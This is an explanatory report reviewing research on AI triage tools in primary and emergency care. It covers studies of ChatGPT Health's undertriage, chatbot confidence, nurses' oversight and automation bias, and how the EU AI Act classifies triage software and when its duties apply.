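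The American comparison has a different problem, because the tool's advice could influence the result. If the tool wrongly told someone to stay at home and they did, the researchers would count the advice as correct because that person did not visit an emergency department. The Canadian tool recognised all ten emergencies in its sample, but a tool that misses a quarter of emergencies would still recognise all ten in about one in 18 samples of that size. In Canada and Finland, patients used the tools after arriving at a clinic or hospital, so the samples did not include people who wrongly stay at home, the group it is most important for online triage to reach.

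The evidence that online triage does not harm patients is weaker still, because none of the four studies assessed adverse events. The Finnish researchers came closest by individually reviewing the 21 most serious disagreements, and they found that none had compromised a patient's safety. None of the studies followed patients over the longer term.

The three studies that Alamoudi and colleagues pooled covered only 1,303 patients, so even a thorough search for harm could miss a rare one. If none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 430. At that rate, a tool that handled all 8.3 million online requests made to English general practices in October 2025 would seriously harm about 19,000 people. This figure is the upper limit that the data could allow, not an estimate.

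Pooling the studies gave a safe triage rate of 90.8%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. The reviewers treat this figure as exploratory because the studies defined safety differently.

### The ChatGPT Health study

In February 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then tested 16 versions of each scenario, varying details such as the patient's race, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient lacked transport. This produced 960 responses.

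ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of the emergencies it was tested on. Mount Sinai reports that the tool did well with textbook cases such as stroke, but that in one asthma scenario it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Its suicide alerts, meant to direct people at high risk to a crisis line, appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves.

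*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure of 52% comes from only 64 of the 960 responses. Just four vignettes had an emergency department as their only acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each condition had one version with measurements and one with symptoms alone. Each vignette had 16 variants, giving 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health undertriaged 33 of them.

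Most of those 33 errors concerned asthma, which ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 28 of 32 responses (88%), compared with 5 of 32 for ketoacidosis (16%). Asking about the same patient 16 times can show how consistent a tool is and whether irrelevant details sway it, but it shows very little about how the tool handles other kinds of emergencies.

### What the replication changed

The original prompts required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether this exam-like format caused the failures. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

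Their first experiment used 17 new scenarios, and the answer format seemed to cause the errors. When five models had to answer an asthma case by choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in prose, both recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right in all 25 attempts with each format.

The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes and six models, and its results were the opposite. The researchers rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. They then varied the wording and the answer format separately.

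| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Letting the models answer freely made them slightly less accurate overall and made the apparent undertriage of emergencies much worse. Part of the reason is the scoring, in which two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted each prose answer into a letter. On the emergency vignettes, every answer they counted as undertriage was a C, meaning care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if a glucose or ketone test was high or if they could not test. Across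 all the vignettes, about 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A real patient could have replied with that information, but the study ended each exchange after one message.

The physician who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed with some of the reference levels. For example, one asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician did not think going to hospital immediately was the only defensible advice. This was one physician's opinion of a small, deliberately difficult sample, so it does not show that the models' advice was safe.

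Another reanalysis suggests that many of the errors came from caution about sending people to hospital unnecessarily. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, then separately for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is R times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency exceeds 1 / (1 + R). This threshold is 50% when R is 1 and about 17% when R is 5, so of these two cases, a patient with a 25% chance of an emergency should go to hospital only when R is 5.

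ChatGPT Health, which reportedly ran on the small model GPT-5-mini, caught about 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other cases. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share it caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in unnecessary referrals. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, so caution about referral does not fully explain its results. The researchers worked partly at Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, and they could not reproduce ChatGPT Health's settings.

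The original study still shows that ChatGPT Health, as it stood in early 2026, repeatedly advised patients with asthma to wait when three physicians thought they should go to an emergency department. The finding about suicide alerts also stands, since neither reanalysis examined it. But 52% is not a sound estimate of the share of all emergencies that the product misses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that measured undertriage depends heavily on the form of the answer, but they have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe. They have also withdrawn an earlier claim that natural conversation improves a model's triage, because their second experiment did not support it.

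### Psychiatric emergencies and misplaced confidence

A tool would be safer if it warned users whenever it was likely to be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots' statements of confidence do not provide this warning. The researchers gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. A language model had written the cases, a psychiatrist had checked them, and every message contained all the facts needed to choose a level.

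The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), in each case recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often noted that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but justified the delay by saying the person was not actively suicidal or violent.

The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23 of these errors, but they did so in 95.6% of all their ratings, so this does not mean that they were surest when they were wrong. Even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, they would express high confidence in all 23 errors about one time in three. A service cannot use confidence that is nearly always high to decide which cases a clinician should check. *ELICITED* (2026), which tested models that gather information through conversation, similarly found that most were at least as confident when they placed level 1 or 2 patients at level 4 or 5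 as when they were right.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. These mistakes are safer than the reverse, but sending so many people to emergency care would fill departments with patients who could have waited. For people who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the correct level only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. Clinicians also found the middle levels difficult, and pairs of them agreed on 63.1% of ratings overall.

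ChatGPT Health made the opposite error, at least with asthma, so a chatbot's tendency to send people to hospital seems to depend on the product and the cases as well as the underlying technology. Two Microsoft employees co-wrote the psychiatric study, which tested underlying models rather than the products patients use.

### Models that return probabilities

With a newer kind of software, the decision model, a developer supplies the patient's details, a question and a list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI's Jev was the first of these, and other companies have since released similar models. They are fast and cheap, which makes them attractive to a service with millions of users. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which Jev made 925 triage decisions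 in under two minutes, at about two cents per thousand.

The researchers showed Jev cases in stages and asked it to choose between urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care and a request for more information. It chose urgent care at 22 of the 26 points where the patient needed it. It asked for more information at three of the 37 points where that was the right answer, and the best of four general language models did so at ten. At the rest of those 37 points, the models recommended some form of care before they had enough information.

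When Jev was asked separately whether it had enough information, it recognised 36 of the 37 points where it did not, but also asked for more at 54 of the 98 where it did. An unnecessary question matters little for a patient with a rash, but could delay care for someone with chest pain. Checking for red flags before asking whether information is missing would reduce that risk.

The probabilities also need careful handling. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven openly available decision models, using triage notes among other material. These models return a "confidence" score alongside the probabilities, but Delaunay found that it is just the highest probability on a different scale, so checking it as well gives a service no new information. On some models, putting several questions in one request changed the answers, although the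 developers recommend this in their documentation to save money. A service that added a question about allergies could therefore unknowingly change how urgently the tool ranked its patients.

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compared decision models on 15 medical datasets. Jev rivalled leading models on tasks that depended mainly on text but did worse on those that depended on numbers, which is a serious weakness if patients enter their own pulse or temperature. Most of the models were also poor at detecting when none of the permitted answers was right.

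### Judging more than the acuity level

An online tool can choose the right triage level and still fail if the patient misunderstands the advice or the nurse receives a misleading summary. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes *SAFE-Triage*, a method that assesses the triage level, the patient's understanding of the advice and the summary for the nurse. Clinicians and lay people rate a tool's answers, software measures features such as readability and consistency, and a language model acts as an extra judge. The researchers also simulate rare diseases and conditions that a clinician must not miss.

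In a comparison using the method on 10,030 cases from hospital records, a language model that had only a prompt undertriaged 13.1% of patients, while a version that also had a set of rules undertriaged 29.8%. Overtriage was similar, at 29.5% without the rules and 27.4% with them.

The difference was greatest among the sickest patients. Both versions ranked most level 1 patients too low, but the version without rules nearly always placed them at level 2, which should still send someone at home to hospital at once. The version with rules placed 45.1% of them at level 3 or lower. Adding rules therefore does not automatically make a language model safer, though these results count against only one set of rules.

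With rules, the model gave the same acuity level in all 20 repetitions of each of 40 test cases, while without them it gave its most common answer 85% of the time. Readability formulas also favoured the version with rules, yet both clinicians and lay people found the version without rules clearer. A hospital that looked only at consistency would therefore have chosen the wrong version. A language model used as a judge agreed with the clinicians about which version was better, but its scores for individual answers matched theirs only weakly. Automated scores can help developers compare drafts, but they cannot yet replace human reviewers.

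The cases came from histories that hospital staff had already taken and organised. Patients at home have to provide that information themselves, so the error rates could be higher in real use. Clinicians rated both versions lowest on whether the tool had asked enough questions.

### People who cannot use the tools well

Younger, richer and better educated people use online consultations more than others do, according to a systematic review cited by Alamoudi and colleagues. The effect on patients' health is uncertain. Patients may struggle to use a tool if they have no smartphone, read poorly, see badly or speak little of its language, and those who are confused or breathless may be unable to complete a form. Reviews of symptom checkers have found that the tools' assessments often differ from clinicians' when patients have several illnesses or are using a second language.

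The primary care studies cannot show how much accuracy varies between such groups. None of the four recorded patients' language or disabilities. Three mentioned digital skills as a possible barrier, but none measured them. Three recorded age and sex but did not compare accuracy by either.

Even a perfectly accurate tool could leave these patients worse off. Suppose a general practice has 30 same-day appointments. From seven in the morning, software ranks online requests within seconds, and staff fill 25 appointments by nine. An 84-year-old woman who began telephoning at eight reaches the receptionist at nine and competes for the last five. The software ranked the online requests correctly, but her request was not included. The practice could avoid this if staff asked callers the same questions, added their requests to the same queue and held back some appointments until no callers were waiting.

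Friends and relatives can also answer for a patient, but they may not know about a symptom or a drug, and a patient may hide domestic abuse or suicidal thoughts from them. A tool should therefore record who is typing and show this to the staff who receive the summary.

### When the patient does not follow the advice

In the American COVID-19 study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have sought care elsewhere, improved or correctly judged that the tool was too cautious. Others may have been unable to go because they had no transport, could not afford the bill or had nobody to look after their children.

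Suppose 100 people with emergencies use an online triage tool, and 90 get advice to go to hospital while 10 get advice to wait. If 70% of the 90 follow the advice and two of the 10 go to hospital anyway, 65 people arrive. Raising the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would bring in two or three more. Persuading 80% of those advised to go, instead of 70%, would bring in nine more. A developer might therefore do more good by explaining the danger clearly, or by asking whether the patient can get to hospital, than by making the tool more accurate.

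Following the advice can also be a mistake. In the Dutch study, 60% of the patients whom the app had overtriaged intended to follow its advice. Too many false alarms may lead people to ignore a correct warning.

A health service can check whether a patient has acted on its advice. Under the rules in *TeleMedBench*, a referral or appointment on file does not mean that the patient has received emergency care. If the man with chest tightness does not arrive, a nurse could telephone him, provided the service has staff on duty at that hour and knows which hospital he was going to. A general chatbot's maker would not normally know that he had not arrived.

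The same gap makes harm difficult to investigate. If a tool tells a patient to wait, the patient may collapse at home or go to a hospital that has no record of the session, where doctors may not think to ask about it. A coroner or safety investigator would need the patient's exact answers, the questions and advice on the screen, the software version, and the time staff opened the summary. Alamoudi and colleagues want services to keep such logs, and report that few studies of AI triage include systematic incident reporting. Without the logs, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the tool gave bad advice, the patient left out a symptom, or nobody read the summary in time.

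## Can nurses catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A patient who gets bad advice online may act on it before anyone else sees it, but in an emergency department a nurse sees the software's suggestion first and can usually override it. Many people therefore argue that a triage model can be safe despite its errors, because the nurse will catch them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same hope across medicine, where clinicians are supposed to be a "safety net" when software fails because of a technical fault, bad data or a cyberattack.

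To correct the algorithm's mistakes at the triage desk, a nurse must notice that a suggestion is wrong, have information the tool lacks, have time to act on it, and be free to disagree.

Nurses often know more than the tool. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* describes interviews with Swedish nurses who felt they had lost their "clinical ear" when triage moved from telephone to text, because they could no longer hear urgency in a caller's breathing or hesitation. CONCERN, the ward warning system that reduced deaths in the trial of 74 hospital units, uses such impressions. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that it calculates risk partly from how often and when nurses check on a patient.

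Triage nurses have much less time than ward nurses to form an impression of a patient. In China, they have three to five minutes to gather the facts and assign a triage level, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. A nurse who doubts the tool has to fit any extra questions into those minutes.

A nurse who expects to be blamed for a bad override may also go along with the tool, even when the change she wants is within TriageGO's usual one-level limit. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, a surgical trainee said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says."

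### Nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

If nurses have information that a model lacks, adding their judgement to its output should improve the predictions. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. For two months in 2024, 574 triage nurses recorded whether they expected doctors to admit each patient. The researchers compared the nurses' answers for 46,912 visits with the predictions of a model trained on earlier visits.

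| Measure | Nurses | Model, at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Admitted patients correctly predicted (sensitivity) | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Predicted admissions that proved right | 52.2% | 60.6% |

The percentage of correct predictions makes both look better at predicting admissions than they were. The figures imply that doctors admitted about a fifth of the patients, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been right about 80% of the time. The other two rows are more informative, and the model did better in each.

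Adding the nurses' answers did not help. The model alone was right for 86.7% of visits at a threshold of 50%, and the combination was right for 86.2%. But the method of combining them was crude. The model and the nurse each had one vote, and a prediction of admission needed more than half of the votes, so both had to predict it. A nurse could therefore cancel an admission that the model predicted, but could not add one that it had missed.

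The model also already drew on much of the nurses' judgement, because it used their typed notes and the acuity levels they had assigned. The acuity level was one of its three strongest single predictors. The study therefore suggests that a nurse's yes or no adds little to what she has already entered, not that her input is unnecessary. Her answer may add more when she feels sure. Nover and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they were confident, and who suggested letting nurses overrule the tool in those cases.

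The study has only limited relevance to triage, because its model predicted admission rather than urgency. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but may go home the same day. An infected leg ulcer may require a hospital bed, but the patient can safely wait for one. Doctors admitted only 38.6% of the patients at level 2. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the model as a way to plan beds. The researchers also did not run the model live, so no nurse had to decide whether to overrule it.

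### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite other evidence that should have changed the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. At triage, a nurse with this bias might see that a patient is grey and sweating but leave him at level 4 because the software suggested it.

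The opposite error is to ignore good advice. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes one form of this, algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperforms them. Ignoring good advice may be the more common error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review, not limited to medicine, in which people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it.

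Overtrust and resistance can occur in the same department. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* reports a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, of whom 26.8% tended to trust AI too much and 32.2% resisted it. A manager who looked only at the average override rate might find it reasonable and miss both groups.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can test whether clinicians catch errors by giving them advice known to be wrong. The experiment closest to triage involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an essay by the researchers in AI Frontiers, describes how each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient. They saw some cases without AI help and others with a predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting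 relevant data, or both.

Participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, compared with working without help. A fall of 100% means that people can no longer tell emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that they worry more about the non-emergencies. Participants easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong when they worked on their own, so the predictions misled them even when they had the information they needed.

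Qualified clinicians make similar mistakes, though experienced triage nurses might do better than these participants, most of whom were undergraduates. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds for skin damage caused by moisture. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct answer about tenfold, and incorrect advice made participants less accurate.

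Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people would notice an AI system getting worse. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

The accuracy of participants' final answers fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They rejected more than half of the wrong advice at the end, but still did worse than participants who classified the recordings before seeing any advice. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the algorithm getting worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. The algorithm's decline was much faster than most real drift would be, which should have made it easier to notice. Participants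 also became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers had not become less accurate.

Teaching clinicians about AI does not reliably prevent them from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases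 fell by about 28 points.

Experience seems to help somewhat in catching mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, 12 of which came with incorrect suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was incorrect. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the heart sound experiment, however, experience made no difference.

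The most encouraging result comes from a London study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), which put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctors chose drug and fluid doses and then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% if asking for a senior colleague's opinion counts as catching the error.

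These errors were extreme, such as a large increase in a blood pressure drug for someone whose pressure was already high. The doctors could examine the "patient" and had no time pressure. A triage nurse might likewise catch a suggestion of level 5 for someone struggling to breathe. She is much less likely to catch a suggestion of level 3 for a patient who belongs at level 2 because of heart disease missing from the record.

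### When overriding helps

The London doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. That may do little harm with drug doses, because a doctor can replace one safe dose with another, but any change to a correct triage level makes it wrong.

Suppose a tool assigns the correct level to 850 of 1,000 patients, and nurses override its suggestions at the same rates as those doctors. They would change 83% of the 150 wrong levels and 29% of the 850 right ones. Even if they corrected every wrong level they changed, they would fix about 125 errors and introduce about 247.

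To break even with this tool, nurses would have to be at least 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one (850 divided by 150). With a tool that was right for 95% of patients, they would have to be 19 times as likely. A more accurate tool is therefore harder for a nurse to improve on. In the first block of the heart sound experiment, participants using a 90% accurate system were right 81% of the time.

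This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If a nurse correctly raises one stroke patient from level 4 and unnecessarily raises five other patients from level 4 to level 3, she makes the ranking less accurate but probably does more good than harm. Hospitals should therefore record how often nurses override the tool, whether they move patients up or down, and what happens to those patients.

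### What to show the nurse, and when

Software designers can try to make errors easier to catch, for example by having the nurse choose a triage level before she sees the suggestion, so that it cannot shape her first impression. The evidence is mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that judging first helped trainee teachers resist bad advice. It did not help in the heart sound experiment. When the system was always wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing its advice, compared with 65% of the time for those who saw the advice first.

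*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial of 70 American physicians working on written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75%. The researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently, but when it received the physician's answer along with the case, its own answer tended to follow the physician's. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep the nurse's choice out of the software's input.

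Judging first shouldn't add false alarms in itself, but it takes time. An extra 20 seconds for each of 200 patients a day adds up to more than an hour of nursing time.

Another idea is to give reasons for each suggestion. A nurse who reads that a low score is based on "no known heart disease" could then see the mistake if the patient has just told her about his heart attack. In experiments, however, reasons have done little to stop people from following bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that notes highlighting relevant data had very little influence once participants saw the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. In the London simulation, doctors looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations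 can even increase trust in wrong advice.

Hong and colleagues found that clinicians consider technical charts a burden and prefer explanations written as short summaries that follow clinical guidelines. Software could also summarise the patient's record without suggesting a triage level. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* had fewer concerns about such summaries than about recommendations, though some worried that the summaries might be incomplete. In the Ohio State experiment, notes without a prediction influenced participants in the same way as predictions, but less strongly. A wrong summary would therefore probably do less harm than a wrong suggested level, though accurate summaries would also help less.

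Flagging missing data seems more promising, because it gives the nurse a question to ask. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that software show when it is uncertain, but did not test this. Incomplete records are so common in the United States, however, that a general message about missing history would appear for most patients, and nurses would soon stop reading it. A prompt that appears only when the missing fact could change the triage level would interrupt them less often.

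In the most cautious design, the tool can raise the urgency level a nurse assigns but never lower it. The table shows what this might do in a department with 10,000 visits and 200 critical patients. Nurses' sensitivity (65.9%) and specificity (83.4%) come from the Kaiser Permanente data. The tool is assumed to have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and to err independently of the nurse.

| Patient is treated as urgent if | Critical patients found | Critical patients missed | False alarms |
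|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse says so | 132 | 68 | 1,627 |
| The tool says so | 160 | 40 | 1,960 |
| Either says so (the tool can only raise) | 186 | 14 | 3,261 |
| Both say so | 105 | 95 | 325 |

The raise-only rule finds about 55 more critical patients than the nurse does alone, with about 30 extra false alarms for each additional patient found. The real gain would probably be smaller, because patients who look well to the nurse often have reassuring vital signs too, so the tool would miss many of the same critical patients the nurse misses.

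In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, the physician placed 129 of 1,505 children at level 2, and Grok 3 moved another 172 up from level 3. If a hospital had used Grok 3 under a raise-only rule, the level 2 queue would have more than doubled, and the children who belonged there would have waited behind others who did not.

A raise-only rule also gives up one of the main benefits that supporters claim, since the biggest change after Yale New Haven adopted TriageGO was a move towards levels 4 and 5. The rule does not guarantee that undertriage will fall either, because nurses who know that the software can only raise a level may become less careful, assuming it will catch anyone they rank too low.

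### Tired nurses and fading skills

Frequent false alarms weaken the nurse's check on the software. With the tool in the table, a department that sees 200 patients a day would get about 42 flags, only three of them for critical patients. Nurses might start to dismiss flags without looking.

The Romanian survey fits this account. Of the factors measured, alert fatigue was most strongly linked to nurses' intention to override alerts. The link was weaker among nurses who felt able to speak up in their team without being punished. The survey covered one hospital at one time and asked about intentions, so it cannot show that fatigue makes nurses ignore good warnings. In *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, nurses described a related strain. They had to check the software's output against other sources, which used up some of the time and effort the software was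 supposed to save.

If nurses seldom check the tool's suggestions, they may lose the skill to do so. Judging who is likely to deteriorate, for example, takes experience with many patients. A nurse who accepts a suggestion for each patient gets less practice at this, and a new nurse may never learn it. The hospital would then be relying on nurses to catch errors with a skill the tool had helped weaken. Schlicker and colleagues think asking clinicians to judge first may help preserve their skills, even though it did not make them more accurate in the experiment.

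Supporters of the tools can fairly reply that nurses without software also make mistakes, especially when they are tired or the department is full. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates of 14.5% to 33%. In the study of children, nurses gave level 2 to only 48 of the 129 patients whom the physician put at that level. A tool can be worth using even if nurses miss some of its errors, provided that nurses who have it miss fewer urgent patients than nurses who don't.

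On a busy shift, with 30 people waiting, a nurse working alone is more likely to overlook a sick patient, so good advice helps her more. But she also has less time to question bad advice. A trial that ran mostly on quiet days could therefore underestimate both the benefit of the tool and the harm from its errors.

Hospitals can test how well their own nurses triage with and without the software. For a small random sample of patients, the software could withhold its suggestion until the nurse has recorded a triage level, then let the nurse change it. Few patients would be worse off for the short delay, and the nurses would keep some practice at deciding alone. After a year, the hospital would know how accurate its nurses still were without help, and how often they had changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the suggestion.

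## What regulators require of triage software

Nurses will miss some of a tool's errors, so it matters who checks the tool before they use it. Regulators check it under medical device law and, in the European Union, also under the AI Act. How much they require depends mainly on what the developer says the software is for.

### When software counts as a medical device

In the European Union, the United States and Britain, software is generally a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The same code can therefore be a device in one use and not in another. The Mount Sinai model, for example, predicts which emergency patients doctors will admit. It is probably an administrative tool if managers use it only to plan how many beds the wards will need, but probably a device if its prediction appears beside a patient's name at the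 triage desk and helps the nurse decide whom to treat first.

Regulators classify a product by its intended use because they have to classify it before anyone has used it. But a developer can't avoid regulation through careful wording alone. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act considers marketing and instructions as well as technical documents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). It also counts any foreseeable use that the developer has not explicitly excluded. A hospital that changes a tool's purpose, for example by using a bed-planning model to rank patients, may take on the developer's duties.

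Rules that classify software by its intended purpose fit general chatbots poorly. A symptom checker and a general chatbot might give a man with chest tightness identical advice, yet only the symptom checker would clearly be a medical device, because its maker sells it to give such advice. How many people use the chatbot in the same way matters less in law.

### What the EU's AI Act demands

Most of the duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by use. Point 5 includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", along with systems that set priorities for sending out police, firefighters and medical aid.

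The wording is clumsy because it refers to dispatching triage systems, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) clarify it with examples. Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. So is a chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is. Software that schedules appointments, or estimates recovery times so that managers can plan beds, falls outside this entry.

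A triage system is still high-risk if a nurse checks its output. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and that oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as showing rescuers where casualties are without judging whom to treat first. But a system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, and profiling includes evaluating someone's health from their personal data. A triage score does this, so its developer would struggle to claim the exemption.

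Before selling a high-risk tool, the developer must:

- assess the risks to patients and reduce them
- check that the training data represent the patients and setting the tool is meant for
- document how the tool works, and build in automatic logs
- tell the hospital how accurate the tool is and where it is likely to fail
- design it so that staff can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it.

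The developer must then show that the tool meets these requirements, and monitor it after sale. The duty to allow overrides could conflict with current practice at most hospitals that use TriageGO, which let nurses move only one level from its suggestion. Under the law, the person in charge should be able to disregard the output altogether.

Hospitals also have duties, which Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, lists as correct use, human oversight, monitoring and, in certain cases, transparency towards the people affected. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. If the hospital finds that the tool may be dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the developer. A public hospital must also assess how a tool listed in Annex III could affect patients'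 fundamental rights before using it, and must tell patients that the software is helping to make decisions about them.

### Which deadline a triage tool faces

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records a vote of 423 to 57 to move the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded as safety components in products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that the delay does not change the substance of the Act's approach to risk. One lighter duty has applied since August 2026. Chatbots that deal with patients must disclose that they are AI, according to the compliance company Validaitor (2026).

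A triage tool that is also a medical device could face either the 2027 or the 2028 compliance date. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the 2028 date applies to devices classified this way. But Annex III also lists emergency triage, and the 2027 date applies to the uses listed there.

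Under the Commission's draft, triage tools that meet the conditions for devices are high-risk under the device rule, which points to August 2028 for those tools, and Annex III covers the rest. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both rules at once, which would bring in the earlier 2027 date. One paragraph of the draft gives that reading some support, because it says that devices within the triage entry are "also" high-risk under the device rule. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a Portuguese commentary on an earlier version of the amendment, likewise warned that the 2027 date might apply to some medical devices.

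| Triage tool | Why it is high-risk | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the queue but is not a medical device | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device that an outside body must assess | Device rule in Article 6, and possibly Annex III too | 2 August 2028, or 2 December 2027 if both apply |
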